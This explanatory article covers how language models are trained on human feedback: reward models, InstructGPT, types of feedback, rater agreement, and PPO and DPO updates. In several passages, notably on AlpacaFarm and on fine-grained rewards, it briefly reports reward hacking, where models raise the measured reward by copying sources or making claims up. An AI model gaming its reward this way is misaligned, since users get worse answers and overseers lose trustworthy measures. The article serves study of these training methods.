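# Human-in-the-loop training of large language models: ways to make human feedback go further

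## How language models are trained on human feedback, and what it costs

In human-in-the-loop training of a language model, people judge the model's outputs and developers use those judgements to change the model, once or repeatedly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in building chat models. Typically, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Each judgement is simple, but gathering tens of thousands of them is slow and expensive, so many researchers try to get more improvement from each. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it still unclear how to collect feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias, especially where preferences are subjective.

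Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't necessarily answer the question it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with no further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then Jeb Bush, John McCain and a lot of unrelated web text. Tülu 3, a model that had been through RLHF and other later training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

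### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone sends a language model a message, called the prompt, saying that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model writes two responses. One bluntly tells them that they'll be fine and should practise their slides and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, acknowledging the stress and suggesting a single run-through and some rest. A rater, a person recruited to judge outputs, picks the warmer one, and the recorded choice is one label.

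The language model being trained is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that gives probabilities to possible responses. Training the policy requires scores on far more responses than anyone could pay people to read, so developers first use the human labels to train a second network, the reward model, to produce those scores. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer changed to output a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next token. Training adjusts it until the responses people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.

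The link between those numbers and a person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the notation of Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Y and Y′ are two responses to the same prompt. Write r(Y) for the reward of Y, and exp(a) for the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. The probability that a person chooses Y over Y′ is then

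P(Y over Y′) = exp(r(Y)) / (exp(r(Y)) + exp(r(Y′)))

which is the same as

P(Y over Y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(Y) − r(Y′))))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the reward model gives the warm answer 1.5 and the blunt answer 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that people will choose the warm answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings similarly convert the gap in points between two players into a chance of winning.

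Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the blunt one, and the less expected choice pushes the two rewards nearly three times as hard. The reward model learns almost nothing from a label it already predicts with confidence, yet that label costs as much as any other. Much of the research on efficiency starts from this problem.

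Once the reward model is ready, the people can go home for a while. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. There is a brake. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, subtracted from each reward a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

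reward − β × ln(probability under the policy now / probability under the starting model)

If a response has become ten times as probable as it was at the start of training, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. With β set at 0.1 (an illustrative value), the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.23 points. The policy can still change, but only towards responses whose extra reward exceeds the penalty.

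The brake is there because the reward model is an estimate, and is reasonably accurate only for responses like those that people have judged. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when optimisation goes too far by tracking the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The win rate with human judges at first rose with the predicted reward, then fell while the predicted reward kept rising. Raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose is called reward hacking.

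The process can then repeat, with people judging the improved policy's responses. Data are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model, and off-policy if they come from an older version or a different model. Labels on an older version's responses may not cover the new mistakes that a better policy makes. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model, but they still need people to make those choices.

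### From game clips to InstructGPT

Programs that learn from human advice go back to the 1990s. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers moved from structured advice to numerical rewards in the 2000s and then to comparisons, which are easier for people to give but harder for a machine to use.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that comparisons could be used to train large neural networks. Anyone can recognise a scrambled egg, but nobody can write down a good reward for scrambling one. So they showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, adding an assumed 10% chance that the rater answers at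 random, because people make mistakes even when one option is much better.

With 700 labels, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the tasks' true rewards. Results were more mixed on Atari, where agents trained with 5,500 labels improved substantially in most games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and under an hour of a person's time. Results were poor when they gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, which is early evidence for on-policy data. In Pong, an agent trained with only the early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless identical rallies.

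In a footnote to the same paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a training run on Atari cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, they thought that efforts to reduce the number of labels were already reaching diminishing returns. That was reasonable for two-second clips, but it has not held up for language, where a judgement takes longer and the range of tasks has no obvious limit.

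Five years later, InstructGPT set the pattern for language models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the policy against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels. The team could have repeated the second and third stages indefinitely, but most of the comparisons were between responses from models that had only been through the first stage, so the data were largely off-policy by the end.

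InstructGPT's training method was widely copied because of its results. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The first and last stages of training the largest InstructGPT model took 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

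Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons received a label from only one contractor, "for cost reasons". In a separate test, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors. This is so close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another that reward models have little room left to improve by that measure, and more labels of the same kind would not obviously help.

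### What still needs a person's judgement

Part of this work no longer needs raters, because software can supply the reward when an answer is checkable, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass tests. Lambert's textbook (September 2026 edition) divides the training that follows text prediction into imitation of good answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. RLHF is the main method for preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. The answer to the panicking presenter belongs in this category, since no test suite can measure whether it was kind enough or too long.

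It is hard to say how much of ordinary use consists of tasks whose answers can be checked. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which can't be checked this way, and about 18% were for classification and question answering. Those prompts came from a developers' test page before 2022, so the proportions have surely changed. Even a correct proof can come with an explanation that nobody can follow. AI judges, which are language models that evaluate responses in place of people, do some of the work that such checks can't, often using principles that people wrote.

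### Four costs that go by one name

When researchers call a method efficient, they may mean that it needs fewer labels, takes less human time per label, requires less computing and waiting, or places less burden on users. Surprisingly often, a method that improves one of these does not improve the others.

Label counts are the easiest figure to report, but they are also easy to misread. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips, whereas some earlier work had them compare whole runs. The team used about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work but less than ten times the human time, so the label counts overstate the difference in human effort. A contractor who ranks nine responses for Ouyang and colleagues produces 36 pairwise comparisons but reads only nine responses, and much of the information in those comparisons overlaps. When Ouyang's team shuffled the pairs into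 one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting those pairs at the expense of new ones.

The time each label takes depends on what people have to look at. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. Dubois and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons of written answers, at a median of $21 an hour, which works out at 30 cents and roughly 50 seconds each. Those answers were single replies to simple requests, and a long report or a large piece of code would take far longer to judge properly.

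Developers can make do with fewer labels by retraining the model often, so that each new batch of labels addresses its current mistakes. This takes more computing, and Asghari and colleagues call repeated training from scratch "computationally onerous". Training that depends on people also moves at their pace. In the 2017 experiments, one robot's progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule. Jiang and colleagues say researchers turn to models for feedback partly because hiring people is expensive and collecting their feedback repeatedly is slow.

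Developers can also ask users to compare two answers, though this interrupts people who came to get something done. Users know what they wanted, whereas a contractor reading a stranger's prompt can only guess, a limitation that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. Another option is implicit feedback, which is evidence of approval or disapproval in what users do or write next. Collecting it takes none of the user's attention, but it draws on private conversations. A method that eliminates paid labels can therefore still burden users, who never signed up as raters.

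### Why most experiments use simulated raters

Fair comparisons between methods are very expensive with on-policy data. Each method changes the policy differently, so each needs labels on its own responses, and labels bought for one are of limited use to another. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms with a pool of 200,000 training prompts. At 30 cents a choice, one pass through that pool for a single algorithm would cost $60,000 and take over 2,800 hours of human work, not including any tuning.

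They instead used a simulated rater, a model that replaces human raters to make labels cheaper. Their rater was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into the probability that one is preferred, and draws the choice at random with that probability. To measure a win rate, they averaged these probabilities over 1,000 prompts held out of training. Dubois and colleagues prompted commercial language models to act as 13 different annotators, which cut the cost of 1,000 comparisons from $300 to $12. The simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, while another person matched it 66% of the time.

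Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated a set of methods in simulation, then repeated the work with human labels and human judges, which few others have done. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98, or 0.94 without the ready-made models included for comparison. This is good evidence that a simulation can pick the better of two training methods, at least for short requests, one 7-billion-parameter starting model and a small pool of crowdworkers who preferred long answers.

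Simulated feedback is much weaker evidence about how good the resulting model will be. The policy trained on labels from the simulated pool won 43% of human comparisons against an older OpenAI model, compared with 44% for the model it started from and 55% for a policy trained on human labels. Labels from a single GPT-4 rater, which was more consistent than any crowd, produced a better policy (50%) but matched the results of human feedback less well. The fall in win rate from excessive optimisation disappeared, and a method that people ranked below another came out well ahead of it. High agreement with people on individual choices did not prevent these errors. The simulated pool reproduced the fall in win rate only with human-like inconsistency, which included flipping a quarter of the labels at random.

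The simulator used by Asghari and colleagues draws its choices from the same formula that their reward model assumes. It also judges the final evaluation, so a high win rate means that training satisfied the simulator. The simulator is built on a far larger model than the policies it judges, and they argue that this makes its choices complex enough to give the results a better chance of carrying over to people. That argument seems reasonable with respect to complexity, but it does not address raters who misread, disagree or slow down.

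Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with real contractors and with a simulated rater that always answered according to the true reward, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of label. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except on one task where people did better because they had been asked to favour robots that stayed upright. On most Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. If human labels are half as informative whatever the method, every method needs twice as many, and a reported tenfold saving in labels is still tenfold. But a person may need several minutes to choose between two nearly equal answers and still be guessing, while a simulated rater chooses as quickly as it would between any other pair. The saving therefore shrinks if the method that needs fewer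 labels also uses harder comparisons.

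## What people are asked to give: choices, rankings, corrections and comments

A rater who spends several minutes comparing two nearly equal answers usually notices specific problems, perhaps a wrong date or a paragraph that repeats the one above it. If the rater can only record "A is better", none of that detail reaches the model. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) surveys 141 papers and describes pairwise comparison as "just a very limited way to provide feedback". It also notes that while people benefit from expressing themselves freely, a training algorithm needs input that someone can convert into an update.

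*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) uses a mistranslation to show the different forms feedback can take. A system translates a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese" as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". The rating, marks and edit below are from the paper, and the other rows are added for comparison.

| Form of feedback | For this translation | What it leaves open |
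|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Bad | What is wrong, and how badly |
| Rating | 0.7 | What is wrong |
| Choice or ranking | Worse than another translation | Whether either is any good |
| Marks on parts | "worst" is a major accuracy error, "are" a minor fluency error | What to write instead |
| Edit | "worst" becomes "best", "are" becomes "is" | Why |
| Written comment | The meaning is reversed and the verb is wrong | How to train on it |

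### Verdicts, ratings and choices

A yes/no verdict is the easiest of these to give. It also needs only one response, so developers can collect it when there is no second answer to compare. The reward model described earlier learns from pairs, but a training method called KTO can use single verdicts directly. But a long answer with one false sentence gets the same "no" as one that is entirely false.

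Ratings have degrees, which sounds like an improvement. But Fernandes and colleagues argue that reducing a complicated response to one number can be a hard and ill-defined task, which makes ratings expensive to collect and very variable between people. Ratings may also fail to separate responses of similar quality, and those are the ones a developer most needs to tell apart once a model is reasonably good. (It is also hard to say why a translation that reverses the meaning of a sentence deserves 0.7.)

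Raters who choose between two responses don't need a common scale. But the label is purely relative, so the better of two terrible answers gets the same label as the better of two excellent ones. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that one of two sampled responses is rarely better in every respect. The rater has to weigh, say, accuracy against tone, and the label records only the final choice.

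### Nine responses, 36 pairs

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2), but even if the rater never makes a mistake, these carry only about half the information that 36 independent choices could. This is because some pairs follow from others; if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, and an ideal yes/no question halves the possibilities, so identifying the order takes about 18.5 such questions' worth of information. A rater who misreads one response can also get all eight of its pairs wrong.

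For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. When they shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset, the same response could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted. They dealt with this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. For a prompt with nine responses, training averaged the penalty over the 36 pairs and made a single update, so those pairs together counted as much as the six from a prompt with four responses. This also saved computing, because the reward model processed each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in.

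### Marking what is wrong

Developers can ask people to mark the errors in a response instead of asking for more comparisons. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information in paragraph-length answers to factual questions. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence or clause contained it, so the team worked at the level of sentences and clauses.

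They then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. One checks each clause for relevance and another checks each sentence for factual errors. Both give +1 if they find no problem and −1 if they do. The third scores the completeness of the whole answer. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives each reward at the end of the passage it applies to, multiplied by a weight (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness).

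Their example is the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly answers that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for being false, for a total of −0.2. The second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for being true, for a total of 0.8. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35 after the last word, so training needs many more samples to trace the low score to the first sentence.

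Marking one answer took a worker about six minutes, no longer than comparing four answers to the same question in all six pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes, according to the creators of the dataset used in the study. Workers judged the model trained on marks to be more complete than one trained on preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and it also made fewer errors of the other two kinds. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, with the rest tied. If that covers the same 200 test questions, it is 61 wins to 49, which could easily be luck.

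A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the effect of location alone. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text using an existing toxicity scorer, which they applied either to the finished text or after every sentence. Neither method needed extra labels. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples per prompt fell from 0.19 to 0.13 with one reward at the end, and to 0.08 with a reward after each sentence. Toxicity also fell faster with sentence-level rewards, though they took more computing because the scorer ran more often.

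Splitting the reward creates new opportunities for reward hacking. Without the relevance reward, the question-answering model copied large chunks of its source passages, and its answers became about 75% longer. Without the factual reward, it answered directly and made things up. Someone also has to decide which errors matter for each new task and how heavily to weight them, and label counts don't include that work.

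CH-Wang and colleagues turned marks into training data without needing special reward models. Their annotators read two long answers based on a source document, highlighted what they liked and disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had written the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version of the answer formed a preference pair with the version before it, in which the later version is preferred.

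Marking and explaining took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. In tests on 40 new prompts, the model trained on this feedback had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on plain choices and 1383 for the model before training. On the usual chess scale, the 169-point gap between the two trained models means winning about 73% of the time. But there were only 263 human comparisons across all the models, and the confidence interval for that gap runs from 4 points, which is almost no advantage, to 247, which means winning about four times in five.

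Almost all of this gain came from comparing an answer with a repaired version of itself, and very little from having more pairs. The marks yielded 1,303 rewritten pairs. When CH-Wang and colleagues kept only 277, as many as the other methods had, the rating barely dropped, from 1634 to 1620. Using a single pair per answer, the original and the final rewrite, gave a rating of 1612. They calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per pair, but warn against simply counting pairs.

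A weakness of their method is that nobody checked whether each rewrite was an improvement. The intermediate versions may also be inconsistent in style. Training on them with DPO sometimes broke the model altogether, so the team used a related method designed for pairs that differ only slightly.

### Comments and edits

Written comments let people report problems that no one anticipated, which marks and tick-boxes do not. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives the usual argument for comments, which is that a long written comment contains much more information than a score or a pairwise preference. How much of that information ends up in the model's weights is a separate question.

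Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested an early way to train models using written comments. A model summarised a Reddit post, and a rater described the summary's most important shortcoming in their own words. The model used the comment to write five revisions, a language model picked the one that seemed to follow the comment best, and the team trained GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone. The comment is not in the final training data, so it affects training only through the revision it helped to produce.

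With 5,000 comments, the trained model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the same model trained on 5,000 human-written summaries. The gap could be due to chance, but the result is surprising because the human-written summaries were better than the model-written revisions. The researchers suspect that models imitate model-written text more easily than human-written text.

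Scheurer and colleagues also measured how much the comments contributed. Revisions written without a comment beat the original summaries 59.4% of the time. Adding the comment raised this to 63.9%, and also picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. So the model could make a good part of the improvement by itself, and choosing among revisions helped about as much as the comment did. Even with both, the revision fixed the problem the person had raised only 57.4% of the time.

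When a reward model trained on people's choices selected the best of 64 summaries, the selected summaries beat those of every model trained on comments alone, though generating 64 summaries each time takes a lot of computation. The results were better still when the reward model selected from 64 summaries written by the comment-trained model, winning 50.8% of the time against human summaries. The two kinds of feedback evidently taught the models different things, so a developer who can collect both has little reason to use only one.

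In 2023, the method worked only with very large models. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 removed particular words from a sentence exactly as asked 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Two years later, the 8-billion-parameter model that CH-Wang and colleagues used could rewrite whole passages as instructed, so the need for very large models has largely gone.

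*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is the largest recent collection of comments and edits described here. The team recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries. Three to five people each wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words on each response, beginning with a verdict on how helpful it was. The team kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, and a separate group edited some of the responses to follow them. Nobody edited responses that most commenters had called perfect (nothing to fix) or not helpful at all (easier to start again).

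Many early editors ignored the comments they were told to follow and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits tended to shorten the response, probably because deleting is less work than writing. Wang and colleagues had the work redone, then used the bad edits as examples of what to avoid.

From this material they trained one model to write comments and another to edit. At first the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, because human edits keep most of the original words and copying predicts those words well. Further training with a reward model that penalised copies and bad edits stopped this. The resulting system drafts a response, comments on it and revises it before the user sees anything, so the human comments improve answers without changing the model that drafts them. To improve that model itself, the team ran a scaled-up version of the system on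 about 22,000 prompts and trained the drafting model on the results. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, rose from 85.0 to 88.4.

The most useful test here compares two editing models trained on the same edits, one with the comments and one without. On Arena Hard, the model with comments scored 86.4 and the one without scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited answers. On AlpacaEval, where most prompts are easy, the model without comments did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. The margins of error overlap on Arena Hard, so the results only hint that comments help more on harder prompts. That makes sense, because it may take an expert to spot the mistake in an answer about why someone's cloud software is slow, while an answer about how the US states got their names can be improved without detailed criticism.

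Comments can also train reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses human critiques as a process reward, rewarding the model for how it reaches its verdict as well as for the verdict itself. Users also write unprompted comments in their follow-up messages, which are a separate source of feedback with its own problems.

### Four ways of correcting the same sentence

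These experiments used different tasks, models and raters, so their results don't show which form of feedback is best value. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) held the task constant. Vision–language models take images or video as well as text. The task was to check one-sentence descriptions of short video clips. Half the descriptions were accurate, and the rest had at least one error, such as saying that a person was carrying bags of books upstairs when they were carrying paper towels.

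The researchers recruited 149 people, who took part for extra credit, and excluded 13 for poor-quality work. Each of the remaining 136 used one of four methods: 35 answered yes or no, 31 selected the wrong words, 35 replaced the wrong words and 35 wrote free text. They had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips.

Yes/no answers were by far the quickest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text were the slowest, with no significant difference between them overall. To measure quality, the team divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and counted how many the participant had handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, but the scoring favored it because participants could earn extra credit for adding correct details, whereas a yes/no answer could only be right or wrong.

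Free text lost this lead in the final quarter of the half-hour session, when people writing it sped up and the quality of their feedback fell below that of people selecting or replacing words. Typing a new sentence is tedious by the eightieth clip, and it's easy to write less. The more structured methods make people look at particular words each time, and the quality of feedback from them held up better.

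The team then used the feedback on 80 clips to train two models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, to classify descriptions as accurate or inaccurate. They also tried using a language model to turn the kinds of feedback that take less effort into full sentences, hoping to get the benefits of free text without the typing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten as sentences | Video-LLaVA, rewritten as sentences |
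|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| Yes/no | 80 | 65 | 78 | 26 |
| Wrong words selected | 80 | 57 | 76 | 39 |
| Wrong words replaced | 84 | 68 | 85 | 82 |
| Free text | 90 | 75 | – | – |

Free text and word-level corrections produced the most accurate models, but yes/no answers came surprisingly close and took much less work. Selecting the wrong words took longer than answering yes or no and was no better. Rewriting helped only when the person had already supplied the correction. When the person answered only "no", the language model made up a plausible error, and Video-LLaVA did worse than it had with no feedback.

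The ordering is more believable than the numbers. The test set had only ten clips. More importantly, the prompt included the participant's feedback on the clip being tested. In the yes/no condition, the participant had already answered the question the model was asked, so a model could score well by repeating that answer. The experiment therefore measures how well a model uses feedback in its prompt, not how well it applies past feedback to new cases. Shahriari and colleagues also gave every method the same clips, but not the same amount of human time. They suggest that many reliable yes/no answers may be worth more than a few detailed but inconsistent explanations. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving each method the same amount of human time.

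The timings help explain why detailed feedback seems to add almost no time in some studies and a lot in others. Checking a sentence against a short clip takes seconds, so typing accounts for much of the work. CH-Wang's annotators spent seven minutes on a difficult question and two long answers before they could decide anything, so marking the bad passages added little. If people have to read a lot to give any judgement, it is wasteful to collect only a choice.

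### When to ask a second person

All of these methods depend on raters who disagree with one another, and a developer with money for more labels has to decide whether to get second opinions on old pairs or first opinions on new ones. A simplified calculation helps. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each rater gets it wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

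agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which implies an error rate e of about 16%. Scheurer and colleagues found a similar agreement rate of 70% on selected pairs of summaries, which implies an error rate of 18%. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If their raters chose each side equally often, this kappa corresponds to 73% or 74% agreement.

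A perfectly reliable choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information. With errors, the most it can carry is

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

which is 0.36 bits when e is 16%. An error rate of about one in six thus destroys nearly two-thirds of the information. If three people judge the same pair and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7%.

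Three labels on three different pairs carry up to 1.09 bits in total, while three on the same pair carry at most 0.71. New pairs are therefore the better choice for training, as long as they are cheap to produce. Repeat labels become competitive when preparing another pair costs about as much as a label, for example because an expert has to write the prompt. They also make sense when an expensive step depends on the label. Before paying people to rewrite responses, NVIDIA's team found that when one commenter disagreed with four others, that commenter was usually mistaken. Repeat labels are also useful for test sets, where every wrong label makes a good model look worse. A developer who wants majority verdicts can ask a third person only when the first two disagree, which gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.27 labels per pair instead of three.

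The calculation assumes that disagreement means somebody made a mistake. But two raters would also agree 73% of the time if 46% of pairs had an obvious winner that everyone picked and people chose at random on the other 54% (46% plus half of 54%). Repeat labels would then be useless, because everyone already agrees on the obvious pairs and a majority of three is still random on the rest. Three labels per pair wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both predict a unanimous verdict on about 60% of pairs. Telling them apart takes more raters. Five raters would be unanimous on 42% of pairs if disagreements are mistakes, and on 49% if they come from random choices.

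The two explanations set different limits on how often a reward model can match a single rater's choice. If raters disagree because they make mistakes, a perfect reward model would match 84% of the time, so InstructGPT's reward models, at 72%, could still improve considerably. If raters choose at random on half the pairs, no reward model can exceed 73%, and InstructGPT's were already almost at the limit.

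There is a little evidence that annotators disagree because they make mistakes, at least in summarisation. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time on selected pairs, and with one another 70% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the annotators erred independently 19% of the time, two annotators would agree 69% of the time, about as often as they did. A careful reader will notice when a summary leaves out the main point of a post. Whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation is warm enough is more a matter of taste, and there CH-Wang and colleagues' approach seems better, because they treat differences between annotators as information about the range of things people want.

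Sometimes it is better to ask a narrower question. Workers in the study by Wu and colleagues agreed more about each specific kind of error than about which answer was better overall. The study's reward model trained on overall preferences predicted people's choices only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the one trained to compare completeness was right 71% of the time. Rubrics rely on the same effect by breaking a judgement into separate criteria that an AI judge can apply.

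## Turning feedback into changes in the model: update methods and their timing

Developers have two main ways to turn feedback into changes in the model's weights. They can train a reward model on the labels and then train the policy against it with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Or they can train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, usually with DPO. Both methods can start from the same labels. They differ mainly in which responses the policy learns from, and this also affects how long the labels stay useful.

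### Training against a reward model

The standard reinforcement learning algorithm here is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the reward model, it uses another network, the critic, to estimate the average score the policy would get on a given prompt. If a response scores 1.5 and the critic's estimate was 1.0, the response has an advantage of 0.5, and training makes it more probable. Training makes a response less probable if it scores below the estimate.

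PPO also limits how far the policy can move on the strength of one batch of responses. It tracks a ratio:

ratio = probability under the policy now / probability under the policy that wrote the response

Once the ratio for a good response passes a cap, often 1.2, raising it further brings no gain. This cap is separate from the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which applies throughout training.

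The reward model can score any number of new responses, to prompts that no rater has seen, which makes this route attractive when labels are scarce. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on prompts from a set of school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score its responses. The trained model's accuracy on the matching test rose from 46% to 62% without any new labels. But labels can be reused this way only as far as the reward model generalises, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model did worse on unfamiliar prompts than on the kind it had been trained on.

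The route also requires a lot of memory. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists four models involved in policy training: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and an optional critic. At two bytes per parameter, four networks of 9 billion parameters take up 72 gigabytes, not counting the working memory needed for training.

Some newer algorithms do not use a critic. The best known, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses get rewards of 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Hou and colleagues found training without a critic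 less stable than PPO, and shrank the negative advantages to compensate.

### How DPO removes the reward model

A reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can harm the policy, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes when it introduces direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed with a short derivation that the policy itself can serve as the reward model.

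Write p(Y) for the probability that the policy gives to response Y, and p₀(Y) for the probability under the starting model. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting the drift penalty. For any reward r, that problem has an exact solution:

p(Y) = p₀(Y) × exp(r(Y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Finding it would mean adding up a term for every possible response, so the formula is no use for building the policy. But it can be turned round to give the reward:

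r(Y) = β × ln(p(Y)/p₀(Y)) + β × ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Since Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels:

r(Y) − r(Y′) = β × ln(p(Y)/p₀(Y)) − β × ln(p(Y′)/p₀(Y′))

The right-hand side depends only on the policy and the starting model. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy with the same logarithmic penalty used to train a reward model.

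Suppose the two answers to the panicking presenter are each 100 tokens long and β is 0.1. Before training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the rater picks the warm answer is 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. Now suppose training makes every token of the warm answer 5% more probable and every token of the blunt answer 5% less probable. Over 100 tokens, these changes compound to make the warm answer 131 times as probable as before and the blunt one about 1/169 as probable. The logarithms are now 4.9 and −5.1, and multiplying their difference of 10 by β gives 1. The predicted chance rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31.

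The factor that scales the update to the weights also shrinks as the prediction improves, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 here. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO keeps only two models in memory and generates no text during training, so it needs much less computation and is easier to run. Its weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If the warm answer's log-probability fell to −5 and the blunt one's to −15, the penalty would still be 0.31, even though the policy had become less likely to write the answer the rater liked.

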